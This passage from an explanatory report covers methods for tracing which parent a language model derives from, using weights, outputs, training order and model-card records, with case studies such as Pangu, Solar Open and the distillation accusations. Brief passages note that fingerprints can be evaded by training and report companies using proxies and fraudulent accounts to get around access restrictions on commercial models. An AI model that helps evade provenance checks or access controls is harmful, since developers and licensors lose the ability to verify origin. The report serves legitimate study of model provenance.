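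SeedPrint still detected Code Llama, but a p-value of 0.002 is weak evidence in a large search. An investigator who compared a model with 50 unrelated candidates at a threshold of 0.01 would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false match. Zhu and colleagues' test produces p-values small enough to allow far more comparisons. They remained too small to represent numerically even for Llemma, a mathematics model that the team says was trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

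Zhang and colleagues report a direct cosine of 0.025 for WizardMath, while Li and colleagues report 1.000. The lower figure probably does not reflect a real change in the weights, because another weight-based measure, which uses the last two layers, gave 0.9994 in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. The direct cosine may have been computed on mismatched pairs of weights. If a descendant has one extra token in its vocabulary, its embedding table is longer, and every later weight moves to a new place in the list of weights.

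None of these tests goes much beyond 750 billion tokens of further pre-training. The Arabic model humain-m3 had more than a trillion, so even the strongest results don't directly show what would survive in a model like that.

### Similar training without shared descent

A fingerprint must also distinguish a descendant from an unrelated model with similar training. Li and colleagues tested this with two small models that had the same architecture and were trained on the same web text but started from different random weights. They trained both further on children's stories or computer code, then compared the resulting models with the first of the two originals.

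| Method | Descendant, stories | Unrelated, stories | Descendant, code | Unrelated, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention spread | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.489 | 0.445 |
| REEF | 0.759 | 0.658 | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| Direct cosine | 0.999 | 0.332 | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| SeedPrint p-value | below $10^{-88}$ | 0.902 | $3\times10^{-69}$ | 0.831 |

After training on stories, the unrelated model's attention spread had a correlation of 0.950 with that of a model it did not come from. After training on code, the true descendant's correlation was only 0.489. The measure may therefore reflect architecture and training data as well as descent. In the code test, REEF scored the unrelated model higher than the descendant. Only SeedPrint gave a clear yes or no in all four cases, though the direct cosine also ranked the descendant first each time.

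These models had only 12 layers, so chance correlations between layers are more likely than in a large model. Yoon and colleagues warn that their method may not work on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Still, the results are a reason to check any fingerprint against independent models with similar architecture and data, as well as obviously different ones.

### Merges and error rates

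modelDNA, an open-source tool released in July 2026, combines several weight-based measures. It compares the spread of each layer, the normalisation weights, a sample of the main weights, and singular values. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads about 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and needs about two minutes. A score of at least 0.90 counts as a match, while scores from 0.50 to 0.90 are inconclusive.

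Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose parents the organisations involved had documented. It ranked the correct parent first for all 13, with scores of at least 0.94. The lowest score for a model made by continued pre-training was 0.98. The highest score in 107 comparisons between models from different families was 0.66.

Zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true false-positive rate as high as 2.8 percent if the comparisons were independent. Many of them reused the same models, so the uncertainty is larger. The 107 also excluded cases where the candidate parent was the wrong model but from the right family, on the grounds that such models really are related.

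The tool can also estimate what went into a merge. Suppose two weights are (0.50, 0.20) in a shared base model, (0.60, 0.20) in descendant A, (0.50, 0.40) in descendant B and (0.57, 0.26) in the merge. Subtracting the base leaves changes of (0.10, 0), (0, 0.20) and (0.07, 0.06). The merge must therefore contain 70 percent of A's change and 30 percent of B's. modelDNA does the same with about 500,000 sampled weights for each type of matrix and finds the shares that fit best:

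$$y-x_0\approx\sum_i\beta_i\,(x_i-x_0)$$

Here $y$ is the merged model, $x_0$ is the base, $x_i$ are the other candidates and $\beta_i$ are their shares. If the base were not subtracted, the candidates would be almost identical and their shares would be impossible to separate reliably.

The developer of Monarch-7B had published its merging recipe, which combined three models in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. modelDNA recovered shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 but called the result ambiguous, partly because two of the three models had changed from the base in nearly the same way. For another merge, NeuralPipe-7B, modelDNA's estimates of how the attention shares varied from layer to layer had a correlation of 0.999 with the published recipe.

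The estimate depends on having the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of one model, the tool assigned 44 percent to a grandparent, though it did not classify the model as a merge. The tool does not align models with different numbers of layers, so it also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Deliberate evasion defeats many fingerprints, including some that researchers had considered robust.

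### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. The paper claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling it into a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative sub-networks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. In upcycling, a developer typically creates these sub-networks by copying parts of an ordinary model and then continues training.

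The main evidence was the correlation between the patterns of attention spreads in Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, which was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention, also had similar patterns. As a precedent, Yoon and colleagues showed that Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE, a documented case of upcycling, still resembled the model it came from.

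*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the post also cited as evidence a notice in Huawei's code files that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips, with a new design for distributing work among the experts. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab acknowledged using open-source projects in the code for some basic components. The lab said it had followed the licences and marked the copyrights.

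The copyright notice fits both accounts. It shows that Huawei used Alibaba's code, which Huawei did not deny, but a developer can run borrowed code on weights trained from scratch.

The correlation is harder to dismiss because it was well above the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7. But the comparison group had only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The small unrelated model in Li and colleagues' later experiment reached 0.950, higher than Pangu's average. Pangu is much larger, so that experiment doesn't explain the match, but it shows that a high correlation can arise without shared weights. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know how often independent large models with similar architectures score above 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues did not estimate.

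The paper also cites Pangu as evidence that the fingerprint survives 13 trillion tokens of further training (15 trillion elsewhere in the paper). This is circular, because it assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. The documented descendants of Llama 2 had far less further training.

The dispute remained unresolved. The GitHub repository disappeared, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* noted that an archived copy was still available. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the calculations while the dispute was in the press. A test that matches individual units would be stronger evidence than a correlation of layer-by-layer spreads, because units in two models trained from different random starts don't line up just because the models share an architecture. Early checkpoints from Pangu's training would also help, since a model trained from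 scratch should look almost random at first.

### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

The South Korean company Upstage faced a similar accusation in January 2026. Its 102-billion-parameter model, Solar Open 100B, was its first result from a government programme to develop Korean foundation models. Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source* reported Upstage's claim to have built the model from scratch.

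On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reported that he based this on a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent between the two models' LayerNorm (normalisation) weights. He objected to the use of public money for what he suspected was a fine-tuned copy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Digital Today noted that the claim came as the government was about to announce which of the programme's five teams it would eliminate.

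Upstage denied the claim and held a public verification meeting in Seoul the next day, where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented the company's case. Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at the Korean technology company Kakao, also posted that Solar Open was not derived from GLM-4.5-Air.

The technical objection was to the choice of weights. Sionic AI, the accuser's own company, accepted in a later re-analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, that LayerNorm weights in many models remain mostly positive and close together after training. Their shared average can produce a high cosine similarity even if the models have nothing else in common. The re-analysis gives the similarity in the original claim as 0.99, which can therefore be interpreted only by comparison with the scores of other pairs of models.

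A small example shows the effect. Suppose four normalisation weights are (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) in one model and (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1) in another. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{4.00}{4.04}\approx 0.99$$

Subtracting the average weight, 1, from each set leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), whose correlation is exactly 0. The two sets appear to match only because all their weights are close to 1.

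More generally, if two unrelated layers have weights with the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their expected cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

Weights that vary by 18 percent around their mean would give 0.968, the figure in Ko's original claim. This shows that two models can get such a score without a common ancestor, though it doesn't prove that Solar Open's weights varied by this amount. Normalisation weights are also a tiny part of a model. In a layer 4,096 units wide, a set of them contains 4,096 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in a single square matrix of the same width.

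The dispute ended within days. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that the science minister thanked the heads of both companies and that a presidential adviser praised the "clean resolution". Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* described industry calls for a scientific and transparent system to verify Korean models.

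## Tracing descent from outputs alone

Outsiders cannot compare a model's weights with those of its suspected parent if the company offers the model only through a website or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. Composer 2 is such a model, and its parent became known through a leaked identifier, not through a test. An investigator can usually still download the suspected parent, give both models the same prompts and compare the answers. How much this reveals depends partly on whether the service returns only text or also lists the most likely next tokens with their probabilities.

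### Counting matching tokens

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a fine-tuned model often continues a sentence as its parent would. Their test has four steps:

1. Draw short random prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" is useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
2. Record the first token that the suspect, the suspected parent and several unrelated control models produce for each prompt.
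3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with each of the other models.
4. Check whether its agreement with the suspected parent is significantly higher than its agreement with every control.

Suppose the suspect matches the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest of ten controls on 540. If the two true rates were equal, the best estimate of both would be 58 percent, and the difference between them would have a standard error of

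$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.58\times0.42}{1000}}\approx0.022$$

The observed difference of 0.08 is 3.6 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.00015. If the closest control had matched on 600 prompts, the p-value would have been 0.18, and the test would not have identified a parent.

Each of the ten comparisons could give a low p-value by chance, so the test uses stricter thresholds. The smallest of the ten p-values must be at most 0.005, the next at most 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. In the first example, the closest control gives the largest p-value, so all ten pass.

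Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of public models, without specifying a suspected parent in advance. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of descendants whose parent the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, 1 to 4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
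| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 percent and recall was 80 to 90 percent. Using more prompts revealed more descendants but also produced more false matches, because the test began to detect weak similarities unrelated to descent.

Precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four, chosen at random, it fell to 55 percent for the larger models and below 10 percent for the smaller ones, many of which were specialised. If all the controls are general models, a coding model will seem unusually close to any other coding model.

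### Several parents, or none

A merged model has more than one parent, and a model trained from scratch has none. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore produce a list of likely ancestors, which may be empty. The method measures how much the suspect's answers differ from those of each candidate, then repeats three steps:

1. Find the candidate closest to the suspect.
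2. For each prompt, shuffle the results among the candidates, so that any remaining differences between candidates are due to chance. Do this 1,000 times.
3. If a candidate comes out as close as the real one in no more than 5 percent of the shuffles, move the real one to the list and start again with the rest. Otherwise, stop.

The paper proves that, as the number of prompts grows, the probability that the list contains every true ancestor reaches at least 95 percent. But the proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates whose answers are closest to the suspect's. If an unrelated model's answers are closer to the suspect's than those of the suspect's real parent, the guarantee does not cover the parent.

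Making the 5 percent setting stricter causes the procedure to stop sooner, so it returns a shorter list and is more likely to miss an ancestor. The main protection against missing one is to use many prompts.

Qiu and colleagues used 100,000 prompts by default and drew on 455 models of up to about 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both in 96 percent of cases and averaged 2.1 entries. The two ancestors were a parent and a grandparent, so the result does not show how well the method handles merges.

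The team also proposes using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score", where a high value supports a developer's claim of independence. This overinterprets a high p-value, which means only that no candidate stands out. That could also happen if the real parent is missing from the pool or if later training has weakened the resemblance.

### Getting more from each prompt

A single token reveals little about a model's preferences. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the 20 tokens that each model considers most likely after each of 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". Each prompt takes one run through the model, called a forward pass. The score for a prompt is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two. For example, two lists of five tokens with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43.

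Some tokens are common after almost any prompt, so the method also compares the models' lists for mismatched prompts and subtracts that score. The table shows averages for 32 open-weight models.

| Relationship | Pairs | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
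| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

These scores come from a layer near the end of each model, which an investigator can read only with access to the weights. Comparing the models' final outputs worked slightly better, with a pair from the same family scoring higher than a pair from different families about 90 percent of the time. The figure was 87 percent when the comparison used only the top five tokens. An investigator can therefore make the comparison through a service that returns a ranked list of likely tokens, but not through one that returns only text.

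Another approach is to design prompts for a particular parent. In Hu, Jiang and colleagues' *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), an algorithm adjusts a prompt until the parent gives one chosen token a slightly higher probability than another. The algorithm also keeps all other tokens unlikely so that this preference survives moderate changes to the model. An unrelated model would share the preference only by chance. The investigator prepares about 300 such prompts and counts how many of the preferences the suspect model shares.

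When the service gave token probabilities, the method identified 90 to 97 percent of the post-trained descendants of five parent models. With text alone, it needed 100 samples per prompt and identified 87 to 96 percent. The false alarm rate was at most 1.5 percent in both cases. A developer who knows the exact prompts and token pairs can train a model to evade the test, but knowing only the general method rarely helped.

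### The order of the training data

The most similar pairs in the TokenPrint table shared data, not weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how shared data can cause a false positive in the token-matching test. The developers of Pythia 1.4B separately trained a second model on a version of the same corpus with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on 79.8 percent of next tokens, while one fine-tuned descendant of Pythia 1.4B agreed with it on only 77.1 percent. The test gave the two models a p-value of about 0.00001, although neither came from the other. That p-value accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for other reasons two models might give similar answers.

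Kuditipudi and colleagues instead look for traces of the order of the parent's training data. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, and a model predicts recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. A descendant should therefore predict text from late in its parent's training slightly better than text from early on.

The test takes many passages from the parent's training data and calculates, for each passage $x_i$,

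$$s_i=\ln p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)-\ln p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a model assigns to the passage. Subtracting the score of an independent reference model corrects for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others. The investigator then measures the rank correlation between $s_i$ and the passage's position in the parent's training.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a test over many passages can detect it. With a correlation $\rho$ and $n$ passages, the test statistic is about $\rho\sqrt{n}$. A correlation of 0.005 over a million passages gives a statistic of 5, or a p-value of about 0.0000003.

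This p-value comes with a stronger guarantee than those of the other tests. An independently trained model has no connection with the random order of the parent's data, even if it learned from identical documents. Any correlation must then be due to chance, and the probability of that is known. The test correctly found no link between the Pythia twins.

In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The three clearest failures were small models whose loss on the kind of text used in their original training had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so they had lost much of their general ability.

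The test requires the investigator to have a record of the training order, which is public for Pythia and OLMo but not for most open-weight models. A developer can run the test privately on its own records. To let others check the result, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose the order of only part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles.

Ideally, the service reveals the probability of each token in a given passage. If it returns only text, the investigator can give the model the start of a passage and check whether it produces the next token. With one attempt at each of 3 million passages, this method gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B.

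| Test | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the parent | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Text: one next token per prompt | The same | 500 to 3,000 prompts |
| Qiu and colleagues | Text: one next token per prompt | The same, for every candidate | 100,000 prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | A ranked list of likely next tokens | The same | 250 prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Token probabilities, or 100 text samples per prompt | The weights | 300 prompts |
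| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Probabilities for given passages, or text samples | Training data in its original order | 100,000 to 5 million passages |

Sometimes an investigator cannot query the suspect model and has only text that it may have generated, such as social media posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues repeat the last part of the parent's training with the data in a different order, then check whether the original parent assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. For OLMo 2 7B, 640 tokens of text gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the parent itself generated that text, not a descendant.

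### What continued pre-training does to the signals

Continued pre-training can make a descendant answer less like its parent and more like unrelated models trained on the same new text. Suppose the suspect in the earlier example is trained further on medical papers. Its agreement with its parent might fall from 620 prompts to 560, while its agreement with an unrelated medical model rises from 540 to 580. The test would then fail to identify the true parent and might identify the medical model instead.

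No study described here measures both effects in one experiment, by training two unrelated parents on the same new corpus and comparing their outputs before and after. But there is good evidence that shared data alone makes models alike. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with three other sets of models trained on the same corpus, the Pile. One set, RWKV, uses a different kind of architecture. Corrected scores for final outputs ranged from 0.35 to 0.43, compared with 0.15 for models with no documented relationship. Pre-training on the Pile involves far more shared text than most continued pre-training runs, so a shared medical or legal corpus may have a smaller effect.

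Evidence on how far a descendant drifts from its parent is more indirect. DeepSeek made a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Alibaba's further-trained maths model. In TokenPrint, the reasoning model scored 0.31 against its maths parent. It scored no more than 0.23 against the instruction-tuned version of the general Qwen2.5 7B, barely above the average of 0.22 for unrelated models. A larger DeepSeek model, made directly from the general Qwen2.5 32B, scored 0.57 against its parent and 0.58 against the parent's instruction-tuned version. This suggests that continued pre-training on mathematics removed much of the resemblance to the general model, but the DeepSeek models also differ in size. Comparing Qwen2.5-Math 7B with the general Qwen2.5 7B would be a better test.

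The studies of token matching mostly cover fine-tuned models. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy retraining can hide a model's parent, and Qiu and colleagues found that similarity fell with each generation of fine-tuning. The descendants that Hu and colleagues failed to detect had often lost much of their general ability. Those from Mistral 7B scored about 20 percent lower than their parent on standard tests. Continued pre-training with little replay could cause a similar loss.

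The training-order test has the most direct measurements. Kuditipudi and colleagues treated models partway through pre-training as parents and tested later versions against the order of the parents' training data.

| Model | Further training | Text used in the test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | As many steps again (70,000) | 2.6 million tokens | $2\times10^{-66}$ |
| OLMo 7B | 544 billion tokens | 64 million tokens | below $10^{-10}$ |
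| OLMo 1.7 7B | 2.3 trillion tokens | 256 million tokens | below $10^{-4}$ |

The signal survived more additional training than Thomson or humain-m3 reportedly had, although the test needed more text to detect it. But in all three cases, the additional training used the same corpus as before, and training on a new field or language might erase the signal faster. A Pythia 6.9B model fine-tuned on clinical text still gave a p-value of $3\times10^{-96}$, while a 1.4-billion-parameter version for finance gave 0.64, which is no evidence of descent. Neither result shows what would happen after billions of tokens of medical or financial text.

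Traces in generated text fade sooner. One version of the test counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the parent's training data. With 19 million tokens of text from Pythia 6.9B, the median p-value was 0.0003 without further training, 0.04 after 10 percent more training and 0.29 after 43 percent more.

### Distillation and the accusation against Chinese developers

A distilled student imitates its teacher's outputs, which is exactly the similarity that most output tests measure, so it can look like a descendant.

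Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its own reasoning model, using DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher for comparison. The student's most likely first token matched DeepSeek-V3's on 79 percent of prompts, compared with 69 percent for Llama 3.1 8B without that training. Yet Alibaba's Qwen3 14B matched on 86 percent and InternLM, another Chinese model, on 85 percent. The team attributes this to training data that Chinese developers have in common. The outputs alone cannot show whether the models learned from the same web pages, from the same teacher or from each other.

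Distillation can also obscure a model's parent. In TokenPrint, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student most closely matched another student of the same teacher, at 0.47, while its actual parent, Qwen2.5 14B, came second at 0.46. The actual parent ranked first or second for all five students in the study, so the test still narrowed the search.

A better score would not solve the problem because, as Wu and colleagues point out, no calculation based only on outputs can distinguish two training histories that produce the same outputs.

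The distinction became a matter of national policy on 8 September 2026, when the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies allege that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, using proxies to get around access restrictions and shared subscriptions to save money. They also allege that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction. They accept that distillation in itself is "a legitimate and useful technique".

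American developers had made similar claims earlier in the year. Anthropic attributed more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected such accusations before the September advisory. PC Gamer reported that the embassy called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander", and TechRadar quoted its statement that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that models built this way may not keep their abilities as developers get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*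 (2026).

The accusation also matters for Thomson, Composer 2 and humain-m3, whose parent models came from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. If the agencies are right, an output test might find traces of Claude or GPT in all three, though none was built from the weights of either. A few billion tokens is very little compared with a pre-training corpus, but it could be a substantial part of post-training, for which Olmo 3 used 45 billion.

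Account records like Anthropic's can show that a company collected a model's answers, but not how much those answers changed that company's models. Similar outputs can suggest that one model influenced another without showing how, since answers from popular chatbots also appear on public web pages and can enter a training corpus that way.

The training-order test might help here, because American developers have records of the order in which their own models saw their training data. A student is not independent of its teacher's training, so it could inherit a faint trace of that order. Finding the trace would be strong evidence that the student was trained on the teacher's outputs, but it would not show who put those outputs in the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models that were further trained from the original's weights, not distilled students, so it is unknown whether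 the trace survives distillation.

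## Declared descent: model cards, licences and undisclosed bases

If a developer has named a model's parent and can be believed, nobody needs to test the model's weights or outputs to trace its origin. Most public declarations of parentage appear on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Some licences also require developers to credit the parent in their products. Both kinds of disclosure rely on self-reporting and leave large gaps.

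### How Hugging Face records a parent

A model's page on Hugging Face can include a model card, a document that describes the model's uses, performance and risks. The card can begin with a block of structured data containing a field called `base_model`. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the developer enters the parent model's identifier in this field, or several identifiers if the model is a merge. The site then shows the parent on the descendant's page and lets users search for other models made from the same parent. "Base model" here means any parent, even an instruction-tuned one.

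Linking these declarations produces family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) shows one for IBM's Granite 3.1 with 147 models over five generations. Of the original model's 18 direct descendants, five are fine-tuned models and the rest are quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own.

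The documentation lists four relationships: adapter, merge, quantised and fine-tuned. It has no category for continued pre-training or distillation, so a model trained on another trillion tokens can appear under the same heading as one fine-tuned on a thousand conversations.

All of this is voluntary. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* tells developers that they can publish a model without a card.

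### How complete the records are

Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million models and found cards for 67 percent of them. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found no card for more than half of the 1.5 million models on the same site. The two teams collected their data at different times and may have treated nearly empty cards differently.

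Horwitz and colleagues also found that fewer than 30 percent of models had a declared parent. The rest were either trained from scratch or built on a parent that their developers did not name. The parent field is empty in both cases, so an empty field is not evidence that a model has no parent.

Links can also break after a developer has declared them. Of 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 were no longer on the site. The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, left 3,038 references pointing to a missing page.

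Laufer and colleagues found that model cards get shorter with each generation, with a parent's card on average about twice as long as its descendant's. They also found that about 30 percent of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

In 15 percent of about 320,000 parent–descendant pairs, the descendant's page listed a different licence from the parent's, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires developers to pass its terms on to later recipients. When the licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions. Someone who reads only the descendant's page could therefore miss a duty that comes from the parent. A changed label doesn't prove a breach, though, since the developer may have had separate permission.

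These figures cover only relationships that developers declared. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, trained annotators recorded whether each model derived from another. They were told to consult papers and code repositories when necessary, because model cards lacked some of the information the study needed.

The gaps matter because descendants can reach more people than the original model. Horwitz and colleagues found that half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. If someone discovers a planted behaviour in such a parent, many affected users will have downloaded a descendant instead, and they may never learn of the problem if no record links the two models.

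### Reconstructing the missing links

Researchers have tried to identify parent models that model cards leave out automatically, using the weights of large collections of models. They have to work out which models are directly related and which model in each related pair came first.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, propose a method called MoTHer. It finds related models by measuring the average distance between their weights, layer by layer. That distance is the same in both directions, so the method needs something else to identify the parent. It uses kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

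$$k=\frac{\text{average of }(w-\mu)^4}{\left(\text{average of }(w-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights in one layer and $\mu$ for their mean. If a layer has eight weights, four equal to −1 and four equal to 1, its kurtosis is 1. If six of the weights were 0 and the other two were −2 and 2, the variance would be the same but the kurtosis would be 4.

The team found that kurtosis tends to rise while a model learns from general data and to fall while it specialises. If two related models have both specialised, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. An algorithm then searches for the tree that connects all the models with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link whose direction conflicts with the one the kurtosis suggests.

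On 105 fully fine-tuned image models from five families, the method got 94 percent of the links right, including their direction. It also recovered all but one of the links between five public versions of Stable Diffusion. Recovering these links required reversing the kurtosis rule, because each version was a broader model than the one before.

This method is hard to apply to continued pre-training. A trillion tokens of Arabic is a broad corpus, but narrower than a general model's training data, so it is unclear whether kurtosis should rise or fall. The investigator has to assume one or the other in advance, and a wrong assumption means mistaking the parent for the descendant. The main experiments also used image models, not language models.

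The later atlas project relies on upload dates instead. In more than 400,000 documented pairs, Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent appeared on Hugging Face before its descendant 99.73 percent of the time. Their method works through the models in order of upload:

1. Compare the new model's weights with those of the other models, using a sample of 100 neurons to save time.
2. If the developer has declared the parents, as often happens with merges, use those.
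3. Rule out quantised copies as parents, because 99.41 percent of them have no descendants.
4. Check whether the models closest in weights are also closest in time. If so, they are probably successive checkpoints from one run, and the new model follows the nearest one.
5. Otherwise, treat the close models as siblings and choose the oldest as the parent.

The table shows the percentage of links that each method recovered correctly in three families.

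| Family | MoTHer | Atlas method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.3 | 80.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.5 | 85.1 |

The rule about quantised copies made a large difference. Without it, accuracy on the Llama family fell to 36.6 percent.

The atlas method gets 15 to 21 percent of links wrong, so it is useful for mapping a repository but too unreliable for accusing a company. The evidence on upload dates also comes from developers who declared their parent models, and developers who conceal one may behave differently. A company could keep a model private for a year and upload it after its descendants. Laufer and colleagues note that Hugging Face began recording upload dates in March 2022 and gave every earlier model the same date, so the true dates for older models are missing.

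Horwitz and colleagues also guessed missing licences by taking the most common one among a model's siblings. This was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for always guessing the most common licence overall. The method predicts the licence the developer would have listed on the model's page, and that licence may not match the parent's terms.

### What the licences require

The licences of three widely used families of open-weight models require some developers to credit the parent model. The table compares Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* for Kimi K2, and MiniMax's 2026 community licence for M3.

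| Licence | Required credit | Who must give it | Who needs separate permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | "Built with Llama", and a name beginning with "Llama" for any new model | Anyone who distributes the model, a derivative, or a product containing either | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out |
| Kimi K2 | "Kimi K2" on the product's user interface | Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Nobody |
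| MiniMax M3 | "Built with MiniMax M3" on a website, interface or documentation page | Anyone who uses the model or a derivative commercially | Those whose products earn more than $20 million a year |

The last two licences both use a figure of $20 million, but Kimi K2's refers to monthly revenue and MiniMax M3's to yearly revenue. Suppose a product built on a further-trained model earns $5 million a month and has a million users. If the parent is Kimi K2, the product's developer doesn't have to display a credit in the interface. If the parent is MiniMax M3, the developer must display the credit and get written authorisation first. A smaller business using MiniMax M3 must still display the credit, but only needs to email MiniMax a single notice instead of getting authorisation.

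Llama's licence requires a company to get separate permission if it had more than 700 million users in the month before the model's release. A company that passes that number later does not need permission under this clause.

Moonshot tightened its licence terms in July 2026. According to the software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the Kimi K3 licence requires some companies that sell access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This requirement applies when a company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, even if most of that comes from other products.

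The licences also differ in how they treat distillation. Meta's naming rule covers models trained on Llama's outputs as well as those built from its weights. A developer who starts from random weights and trains on Llama's answers would therefore have to put "Llama" in the model's name before distributing it. The Kimi K2 and MiniMax M3 terms cover derivative works but don't specifically mention training on outputs.

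Even full compliance with the licence leaves an incomplete record, because "Built with Llama" does not identify the parent model's version or size, or whether it was instruction-tuned. A buyer needs all of these details to know what safety behaviour the descendant started with.

### How Composer 2's parent became public

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In the announcement, the company credited the improvement over earlier versions to its first continued pre-training run, but did not name the model the run started from.

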